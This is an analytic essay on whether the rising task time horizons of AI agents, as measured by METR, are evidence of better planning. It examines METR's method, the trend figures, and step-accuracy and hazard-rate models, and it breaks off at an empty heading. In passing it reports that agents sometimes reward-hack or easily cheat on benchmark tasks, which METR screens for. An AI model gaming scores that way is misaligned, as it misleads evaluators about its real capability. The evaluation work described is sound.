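# Task time horizons as evidence of planning in AI agents

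## What planning is, and what a long task might show about it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it submits its work or hits a limit. One common measure of an agent's capability is its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. Task length here is the time a skilled person needs, not the time or number of steps the agent needs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Longer time horizons don't necessarily show better planning, because an agent can complete a long task in more than one way and the measure covers only whether it succeeds.

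### One bug, two repairs

Suppose an online shop keeps its orders, payments and stock on separate machines that send each other messages, and some customers have paid twice for one order. An engineer new to the code might need six hours to fix this. An agent gets the complaint, the code and a set of tests, and can run commands.

One agent starts by reading the logs. It finds that the payment machine sometimes takes more than five seconds to answer, so the order machine stops waiting and sends the payment request again. The agent raises the time limit to thirty seconds. This stops the double payments, but orders pile up because each worker process spends longer waiting. The agent adds workers, but then two workers sometimes change the same stock record at once and the counts come out wrong. It adds a lock that makes them take turns, and the tests pass.

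Another agent asks what would ensure that nobody pays twice. Either repeat requests must never go out, or they must do no harm. Because network delays are unpredictable, the agent gives up on preventing repeats and decides to give every order a payment number that the payment machine accepts only once. This takes three changes in a fixed order. The database needs a place for the number before the payment machine can check it, and the check has to work before the order machine can rely on it. After the second change, a test fails because an older part of the shop sends requests without a number. The agent fixes that, then returns to the third change and finishes. The tests pass here too, so a benchmark based only on the tests gives both agents the same score.

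The agent with the payment numbers was planning, which means deciding which steps to take towards a goal, and in what order, and revising that decision when needed. It used means-end reasoning, which is working out from a goal what would bring it about, to get from "nobody pays twice" back to "the payment machine accepts each number once". It also had to keep track of the unfinished change while it dealt with the older requests. This is subgoal maintenance, which means keeping an intermediate aim active and subordinate to the main goal until the agent achieves it or has a reason to drop it.

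The agent that raised the time limit could have managed with learned routines. A learned routine is a sequence of actions that familiar features of a task trigger, without the agent working out that the sequence leads to the goal. Examples are raising the limit when a reply is slow, adding workers when a queue is long, and adding a lock when writes clash. Both agents showed some error recovery, which means they noticed a step had gone wrong and changed course to still reach the goal. Both also needed execution, which is carrying out steps already decided, such as editing the right file without a typing mistake.

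*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning from execution using the example of an agent that books flights. The agent's plan might be to check the times, baggage allowance and reviews of each flight, then apply any discounts, then choose based on cost and travel time. Execution is looking up each item and combining it with what the agent has already found. An agent could have the right plan and still make mistakes in execution, such as misreading the baggage allowance on the fortieth flight.

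A plan doesn't have to be complete before the work starts. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a range of designs, from agents that write out a full plan before acting to agents that choose one step, look at the result and choose again. An agent that goes one step at a time can still be planning, as long as the goal guides each choice.

A written plan does not prove much either, because it may be required by the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and the action loop. In the basic scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats. For o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, they used a scaffold that has the model write a plan, propose three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and score all six. The scaffold then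 runs the highest-scoring command. Every attempt by o1 therefore contains plans, even when the commands that were run ignored them. Chen and colleagues add that the same model often completes longer tasks in a better scaffold, so a longer horizon does not necessarily mean that the model itself has changed.

### The argument from long tasks to planning

The tempting inference runs as follows:

1. AI agents complete longer tasks than they used to.
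2. Longer tasks need more planning.
3. So AI agents plan better than they used to.

The evidence that agents complete longer tasks is strong. Kwa and colleagues did their work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that progress is still fast and is becoming harder to measure.

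The premise that longer tasks need more planning is doubtful, but it is often assumed without argument. *LIMI* (2025), a paper on "agency", says that long tasks demand strategic planning, which involves breaking large aims into subgoals and adapting strategies to feedback. It treats such tasks as the fundamental test of "agentic intelligence".

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude models at tasks in four domains. They lengthened the tasks in a controlled way and found that planning and memory errors came to dominate the failures. In one example, an agent deletes a database backup before it has finished transferring the data. An agent can't make this kind of ordering mistake in a task with only one step.

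A task can be long without needing much of a plan. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of actions on the best possible route from its depth, the number of nested subgoals or branching decisions along it. Buying headphones for under $200 on a website takes eight actions, from searching and filtering by price through to checkout. A purely sequential job has a depth of one however many actions it contains, while "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has a depth of three. Their experiments do not separate the two measures, because they lengthen tasks by raising the depth. One of their methods joins independent tasks and counts each as a further level, although ten unrelated errands need little planning. The rise in planning errors could therefore come from depth, from length, or from having to keep track of several jobs.

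*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more extreme case, Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. A run can exceed 20 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), yet the individual decisions are simple. The paper also warns against judging a task by the number of steps an agent took, because repeated failures can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80.

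Human working time avoids that problem, because the agent's own mistakes don't add to it. But it depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on repairs to METR's own code, one fix for a missing-file error took a maintainer of the code 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81. Both got full marks. The repair required the same steps from both, and the contractor presumably spent most of the extra time learning how the code worked. Kwa and colleagues also watched 50 recordings of people doing the benchmark tasks, and found that they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to forward a network port. A model that already knows those facts can complete a task that takes people longer without being any better at planning.

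The premise seems most plausible for the kind of debugging the shop needed. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) collects 120 real failures from 11 distributed systems (software spread over several machines), where the visible symptom often lies far from the original fault. *DDBench* (2026) adds that an agent cannot reconstruct what happened by brute-force exploration, because a bug may depend on whether a timeout fires before or after some other event. Routines alone seem unlikely to solve such cases. But the cases most directly require reasoning about causes and a readiness to drop a wrong hypothesis, which overlap with planning but are not the same thing. In DistDebug-Bench, the agent only has to name the faulty lines of code, so it could diagnose every failure correctly without knowing in what order to make the repairs.

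Even if every long task needed planning, the conclusion would follow only if weak planning was what held earlier agents back. The agents of 2023 may have already planned well enough and failed because they got individual commands wrong. In that case, execution has improved since then, not planning, and the conclusion is false although both premises are true. Sinha and colleagues think researchers have already made this kind of mistake, by treating failures on long puzzles as an inability to reason when the models had followed the correct plan for many steps before making an error.

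### Three explanations of growing horizons

The improvement could have at least three sources. Agents may plan better. Their step accuracy, the probability of getting a single step right, may have risen, so that they can complete longer chains of steps. Or they may have learned more routines, so that more of any long task consists of pieces they have met before.

METR, which built the measure, does not say whether success on long tasks comes from planning, care or memorised sequences. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the summary that accompanied its 2025 paper, says that agents struggle with "stringing together longer sequences of actions" more than with the skills for single steps. This could mean that they struggle to choose the right sequence or to get through it without a slip. The paper itself credits the growth in time horizons mainly to reliability, adapting to mistakes,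 logical reasoning and tool use, which is compatible with any mixture of the three explanations. It also suggests that some of the growth since 2024 may come from reinforcement learning on outcomes, which rewards a model for reaching the right result. Such training does not settle the question, because it can reinforce whichever of the three led to the reward.

The explanations do make different predictions:

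| If the growth comes from… | On unfamiliar tasks | Pattern of failures | After an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| better planning | Gains carry over, provided the agent knows what its individual actions do | Wrong ordering and dropped subgoals become rarer, even in tasks with many branches; slips in single steps stay about as common | The agent works out what the failure means for the remaining steps, and undoes earlier ones if necessary |
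| more reliable execution | Gains carry over where the plan is obvious or someone supplies it; finding a plan gets no easier | Slips become rarer everywhere; the remaining failures depend on the number of steps more than on branching | There are fewer errors to recover from, but recovery is no better than before |
| more learned routines | Gains shrink as tasks move away from the training material | Failures cluster where no routine fits, or where the wrong one appears to fit | The agent gives a standard response to the error message, then repeats it or tries another |

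Unfamiliar tasks probably offer the best test of planning, but they are easy to design badly. Turning the shop into a ticket office would change the words, but the agent's usual routines would all still work. A better test would keep the familiar symptom but make the usual fix fail. For example, the payment machine could charge again whenever an order stays open for more than ten seconds. An agent that raises the time limit out of habit would then make the problem worse, and what it does next would be evidence of whether it can plan.

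*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves cannot identify how the risk of failure changes during a task, but that repeated runs can.

The score also hides how an agent behaves after an error, since the 50% horizon counts the agent's own recoveries during a run, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out. Even the full record of a run can be hard to interpret. Kwa and colleagues describe two attempts, by models that are now old, to debug a little Python code. GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and never got past the resulting syntax errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place, failed several times to patch the file, and then rewrote it from scratch, which worked. The rewrite is certainly error recovery, and it might show an agent reconsidering its means in light of its goal. But programmers also habitually start again with a clean file when patches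 keep failing, and a model could have picked up the habit from them.

All three explanations can be partly true, and I would expect them to be entangled in most real runs.

The agent with the payment numbers would very likely write its database change by routine, and it would still have to execute every edit. A good plan can also shorten the chain of steps, leaving fewer chances for error. The useful question is how much each explanation contributes, and on which tasks. Learned behavior can involve planning too. An agent may learn in training to list the possible causes of a fault and test the easiest one first, and if it then derives its next steps from the goal, it is planning. In a mere routine, familiar features of the task trigger the steps, and the agent doesn't check whether they lead to the goal.

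Whether a long task shows planning matters outside engineering because several theories of agency, including Michael Bratman's and Leonard Dung's, treat planning as a mark of agency. Anyone who reads a time horizon as a planning score may then use it to rate an AI system as an agent. Some writers already resist that use. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether horizon length can serve as a general measure of AI agency, since not all difficulties can be sensibly converted into units of time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) accepts a longer horizon as evidence of capability but not of durable autonomy. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes autonomy within a delegated task from a broader kind of agency, which would also include how the system takes up, limits, revises or suspends such tasks over time.

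## How task time horizons are measured and where they stand

METR estimates an agent's time horizon by timing people on a set of tasks, running the agent on the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people needed. Whether a time horizon can count as evidence of planning depends partly on this method.

### From human times to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, and it takes a person about three seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules only from examples. An eight-hour task is to write new graphics-processor code that makes a program for testing trading methods run 30 times as fast, while keeping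 all the program's functions.

METR times professionals who have about five years' experience on average. According to METR's public page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes. METR uses the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), meaning that people's times tend to differ by a multiple, such as twice as long, more than by a fixed number of minutes.

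The mean leaves out everyone who failed, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. This matters on the longer tasks, which come from two collections called HCAST and RE-Bench, because only 286 of the 558 human attempts at them succeeded. Suppose a fourth person gave up on the two-hour task but would have finished it in eight hours. Including that time would raise the task's length to about 2 hours 50 minutes. On the other hand, METR thinks its times probably exceed what an expert would need in their own job, because the people it hires come to each task without context.

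For some tasks, METR has no reliable human completion time, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put such tasks at 29% of the enlarged set METR introduced in January 2026.

METR then chooses a scaffold for the agent by trying the model on a small separate set of tasks. It runs the agent six independent times on each task in the main set (the 2025 paper used about eight runs), with limits on time and tokens. A program scores each run. If the score is on a scale, METR converts it to a pass or a fail using a threshold based on human performance. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. Each run counts as a single success or failure in the calculation, even if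 it took many steps.

The curve that METR fits to these results is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds and t is the length of the task. For each agent, the fit gives h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half.

An agent with a two-hour horizon (h = 120 minutes) and β = 0.86 should succeed on about 80% of 24-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. For the 24-minute tasks, log 120 − log 24 is 1.61, using natural logarithms. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.38, and σ(1.38) is 0.80. For the eight-hour tasks, log 120 − log 480 is −1.39. Multiplying by 0.86 gives −1.19, and σ(−1.19) is about 0.23.

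Written as odds, the same formula is p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, which gives the horizon at any success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which this agent, with β = 0.86, reaches at a fifth of its 50% horizon. That ratio is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For this agent, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 34 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

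The curve describes an average over tasks. Individual tasks of equal length can differ greatly in how often the same agent completes them.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works or how many steps it takes. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They look up less, and can often write in one go code that a person would build up by trial and error. This makes it harder to infer planning from a long horizon. A person may spend two hours making a long series of decisions about what to try next, but an agent that can write the finished program straight away doesn't face most of those decisions.

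### What METR counts as one task

METR's strongest protection against merely long tasks is its requirement that tasks be "coherent, self-contained units of work" that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Searching ten million words of text for a few facts also fails the test, since many people could each take a portion. The rule also excludes a set of ten unrelated errands, which one of Wang and colleagues' methods would count as a deep task.

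METR's example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This example is the best reason in METR's method to expect that long tasks need planning. When parts of a job depend on each other, their order matters, and an early choice can rule out a later one. In the online shop, the payment machine could not check a payment number before the database had a place to store it. An agent that ignored such dependencies would probably fail more often as the job grew.

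But steps that depend on each other do not always require a plan. In a long calculation where each line uses the result of the one before, the work cannot be divided among people, yet someone who knows the method never has to decide what to do next. Debugging can also proceed without a plan. The agent that raised the shop's time limit faced a series of problems, each caused by its previous fix, and solved them by reacting to whatever had just gone wrong. So the rule selects tasks in which planning would help, but an agent may be able to complete them without it.

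The rule also gets harder to apply as tasks grow. Ajeya Cotra of METR points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide between several people, because the right next action depends on everything that came before. She thinks an eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to divide, though its parts keep affecting each other. A month of software work usually divides fairly well. For example, one person can build an online shop's checkout while another builds the page for managing stock. On this view, most projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each, and an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size.

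Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because someone has to divide the project first. Cotra suggests that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for people without the overall picture to carry out the pieces might itself take two months. Very long tasks may therefore need a different sort of planning from hour-long ones, with more design at the start and less continuous adjustment. If the task's instructions or the scaffold already supply the division, the agent can succeed without doing that part of the planning. Cotra also mentions a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a project wouldn't count as harder just because it contains more separable work.

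### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues measured the time horizons of 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2's was two seconds, and o3's was 110 minutes. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of the horizon against release date gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The early part of the trend line can't show growth in planning. To measure the older models at all, the team had to write 66 single-step tasks, which last between 1 and 30 seconds and leave no room for planning. When the team calculated the trend for 2023 to 2025 without these tasks, it was about 20% faster than the trend for the whole period, which they regard as agreement. Because the exponential growth is much the same with or without room for planning, we can't tell from the growth rate when planning became important, if it did.

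In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 131 days, compared with 165 days using the old tasks.

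Part of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. The horizon of one 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. METR also moved to new software for running the tests and compared the two systems on the original tasks. The horizon of o3 was 94 minutes under the old system and 78 under the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 122 minutes to 164. These gaps are small compared with the confidence intervals, but METR suspects that the old scaffold got slightly better results from o3.

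The table below gives METR's January estimates for five models and the later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra reports. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January values are approximate.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
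| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, it needs enough tasks that the agent fails. By Cotra's count, the set had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The task lengths were also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

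METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses a larger set of tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of the new tasks should take people far longer than the original ones, that others are more open-ended, and that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about 10-fold in a year, compared with a little over 3-fold if it doubled every seven months.

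The doubling time in the 2025 paper was nearly seven months, although news reports on the update say the original plot showed four. Four months is closer to the Time Horizon 1.1 estimate for models since 2023. Growth does seem to have sped up, but the tasks have changed again, so comparing the newer figure of 3.6 months with the older ones mixes progress in the models with changes in the test.

Faisal cites the same report by The Information for the claim that a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is second-hand and has no interval. If it means roughly 40 hours, it lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6, a model from February, so the two estimates alone could not establish that the newer model is better at long tasks. The case for rapid growth is strong, but it depends on the whole series of models. In January 2026, Cotra's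 median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours.

### How well human time measures difficulty

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that works out the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together, based on which students answer which questions correctly. They could then examine how difficulty rises with human time without assuming that each doubling adds the same amount.

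Over the whole range, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of how hard it is for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, the curve is nearly flat, and half-hour tasks were hardly harder for AI than two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures the two statisticians tried.

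This mostly affects models from the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models in the data, the curved and straight versions nearly coincide, so the finding gives little reason to distrust a horizon of several hours. It does bear on whether longer tasks need more planning. A half-hour task has more room for ordering mistakes and forgotten aims than a two-minute one, so if these models had failed mainly because they planned poorly, we would expect the longer tasks to be clearly harder for them. Perhaps the tasks in this range needed similar amounts of planning, or perhaps the models failed for other reasons, such as not knowing a particular tool. The curve doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against using human time to measure how much planning a task needs.

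Nguyen and Fithian had tasks of up to 30 hours, and they see no reason in principle why the nearly straight part of the curve should continue for longer ones. It might flatten again or become steeper. Cotra's observation about month-long projects gives one reason to expect a change, because a task that splits into manageable parts may be little harder than its hardest part. This has become a practical problem now that METR has added much longer tasks.

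The human times can also be wrong. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when few people or none succeeded at it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those lengths included, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours could then be as low as about 5 hours or as high as about 28.

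The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all tasks equally wouldn't change it at all. If every task really takes twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles, and the time between doublings stays the same. Kwa and colleagues had also said they were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. An error that grows with task length is more serious, and ErnestScribbler describes one that the published data can't rule out. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should. The true growth in horizons would then be faster than the measured growth.

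A stable doubling time still does not show that ability doubles. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a good example. If equal steps on the scale don't mean equal gains in overall capability, they are even less likely to mean equal gains in planning, which is at most one part of that capability.

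Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the models' abilities directly, without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. The two statisticians suggest that METR's figures may work well as a general score of ability on these tasks, even where the conversion into human time is off. This support is limited because the method assumes that a single number can describe each AI's ability and a single number each task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian examine other parts of the scale but don't test that assumption.

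METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, with difficulty expressed as human working time. It does not score planning separately. Suppose two agents used to succeed at half of the two-hour tasks and now succeed at half of the four-hour ones. One improved because it got better at choosing and ordering its steps, the other because it makes fewer mistakes in its commands. METR would record h = 4 hours for both.

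## How reliable steps alone can lengthen tasks

An agent's time horizon can grow tenfold without any improvement in its planning. Suppose an agent already has the right plan for a job of n steps. It gets each step right with probability p, its step accuracy, whatever happened on earlier steps, and it never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing the job is p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. The 50% horizon is the number of steps for which p^n = 0.5, which gives

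n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has a horizon of 693 steps. Per-step accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, but the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. When errors are rare, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

If each step did one minute of human work, the two horizons would be 69 minutes and about 11.5 hours. That is roughly the gap between METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. Step accuracy could therefore account for the difference between those two models, though nobody has shown that it does.

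The model assumes that the agent has a correct plan. If the agent finds a workable plan for only 80% of tasks, its success rate is 0.8 × p^n, and its 50% horizon still grows tenfold, from 47 steps at 99% step accuracy to 470 at 99.9%. If it finds one for only 40% of tasks, it has no 50% horizon, because even flawless execution leaves its success rate at 40%. Better execution can therefore explain growing horizons only if agents could already plan well enough for most of the tasks.

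### Fewer slips or more repairs

Real agents do repair mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its slips, its lasting failure rate per step is

(1 − p)(1 − r).

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, the chance of an unrepaired slip at each step is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the horizon is again about 693 steps. On a job of that length, this agent slips about seven times on average and repairs roughly six of the slips. An agent with 99.9% step accuracy that cannot repair slips makes 0.7 of them on average. The two agents would behave very differently at work, but we can't tell from a time horizon alone whether an agent slips less often or recovers better.

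The formula ignores the steps that repairs take, and for the same lasting failure rate, a less accurate agent needs more of them. If each repair took five steps, the agent with seven slips would need about 35 extra steps, which hardly matters. An agent with p = 0.9 and r = 0.99 has the same lasting failure rate under the formula, but it would slip about 69 times and need about 350 extra steps, and it would slip again during some of those.

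Even measuring p and r directly would not isolate planning. An agent raises r when it retypes a misspelled command, but also when it returns to unfinished work, as one agent did in the online shop when it dealt with the older requests and then went back to its unfinished third change. Only the shop repair required the agent to keep track of a subgoal. Step accuracy also partly depends on planning, since a bad plan can lead to a wrong step, such as deleting a backup before the transfer has finished.

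### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this kind of model to METR's data. Ord replaced steps with minutes of human working time and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, calls this chance the hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate, success falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope:

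success rate = 0.5^(t/h),

where t is the task length and h the half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-day tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through Monday's work and then Tuesday's. The tasks don't need to divide into equal steps. The model says only that an hour of work carries the same risk whether one treats it as a single task or as six ten-minute ones.

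This would also explain the steady growth in horizons. If the hazard rate halved every seven months, the horizon would double every seven months at every success rate. That fits METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons grow at nearly the same pace.

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The inference about recovery is weak, because the agent that repairs nine slips in ten also has a constant rate of lasting failure, one per thousand steps, and so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. A constant hazard rate implies that the balance of slips and repairs stays the same throughout a task, but we can't infer from it how many slips the agent repairs.

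Ord presented the model as a rough regularity and a baseline for finding deviations. People already seemed to deviate from it. They succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the human data might simply mix people of different ability.

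### Testing the half-life

The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But the ratios for other models are also higher than predicted, so noise in one model's results is not enough to explain the gap.

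Some of the gap comes from METR's method. METR (2026) warned in January that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from one curve with two parameters. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and fitting those failures flattens the curve, which pushes the two horizons apart. METR (2026) examined the effect in March using Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons were about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, a ratio of ten. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the horizons became 9 hours and just over 2 hours, a ratio of less than 4.5. A rough correction for errors in the human times, with the short-task failures left in, gave a ratio of six. Neither adjustment brings the ratio down to 3.1.

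Under the half-life model, an agent with a half-life of 12 hours should complete nearly 99% of 15-minute tasks, so the model does not easily explain the failures on short tasks.

Hamilton (2026) therefore tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the success rate is exp(−(t/λ)^κ). The scale λ sets the length of tasks an agent can manage, and the shape κ sets how the hazard rate changes during a task. The hazard rate is constant when κ = 1 and falls over time when κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. These values agree with METR's horizons, because a 50% horizon four to six times as long as the 80% horizon corresponds to κ between about 0.82 and 0.63. Newer models had much higher λ but showed no clear trend in κ.

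These results changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. Hamilton read the falling hazard as a sign that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they work, and the lower human κ as a sign that people correct errors better than agents do. If this reading were right, the shape of the success curve would be evidence of error recovery, and perhaps of planning.

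### Why a falling hazard may be an illusion

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve without any change in the hazard rate during a task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half the tasks of every length involve familiar work, where an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and the other half involve unfamiliar work, where the chance is 10%.

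| Task length | Familiar work | Unfamiliar work | Average | Prediction from a one-hour half-life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 minutes | 98% | 63% | 81% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 0.01% | 33% | 6% |

This agent's hazard rate is constant within each task, even though it seems to become much more reliable after the first hour, with its success rate falling by only 9 percentage points between one-hour and two-hour tasks. The drop is small because the agent already fails most of the unfamiliar work at one hour, so it has few successes left to lose on that work as tasks get longer. Its 80% horizon is a little over 12 minutes, 4.8 times shorter than its 50% horizon and well within the range that Kwa and colleagues found. The agent therefore fits METR's ratio with a constant hazard rate on every task and no special ability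 to recover from mistakes.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves more generally that any success curve of METR's form that is shallow enough (β no greater than 1) could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, or from tasks on which the hazard rises. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because such data compare different tasks at different lengths.

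Repeated runs can give some evidence of whether the hazard rate changes during a task. To succeed twice at a one-hour task, an agent must get through two hours of risk. If the hazard rate is constant, this is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example above, both have an average probability of 41%. If the hazard rate rose during a task, two one-hour successes would be more likely than one two-hour success, and if it fell, they would be less likely.

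By the same reasoning, if each task has a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four should be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whatever the mixture of tasks. The paper cites an estimate by Merlet Echavarría, from METR's data, that it is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents therefore repeat their successes more consistently than the constant-hazard model predicts, even when the model allows for a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

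*Within-task hazards of AI agents* finds no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. It finds signs that the hazard rises for the five strongest models in METR's original data. This result is less stable in the enlarged task set, and it disappears for all ten of the strongest models when the analysis includes only tasks on which METR successfully timed people. The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task is like a short one continued. METR's data can't confirm either assumption.

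A rising hazard could mean that early mistakes cause later ones, or that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time a person needs. Researchers could separate these explanations only by running the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues do when they score models step by step. For now, Hamilton's finding gives little support to the idea that agents recover better as they go along.

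### Failures that cluster by task

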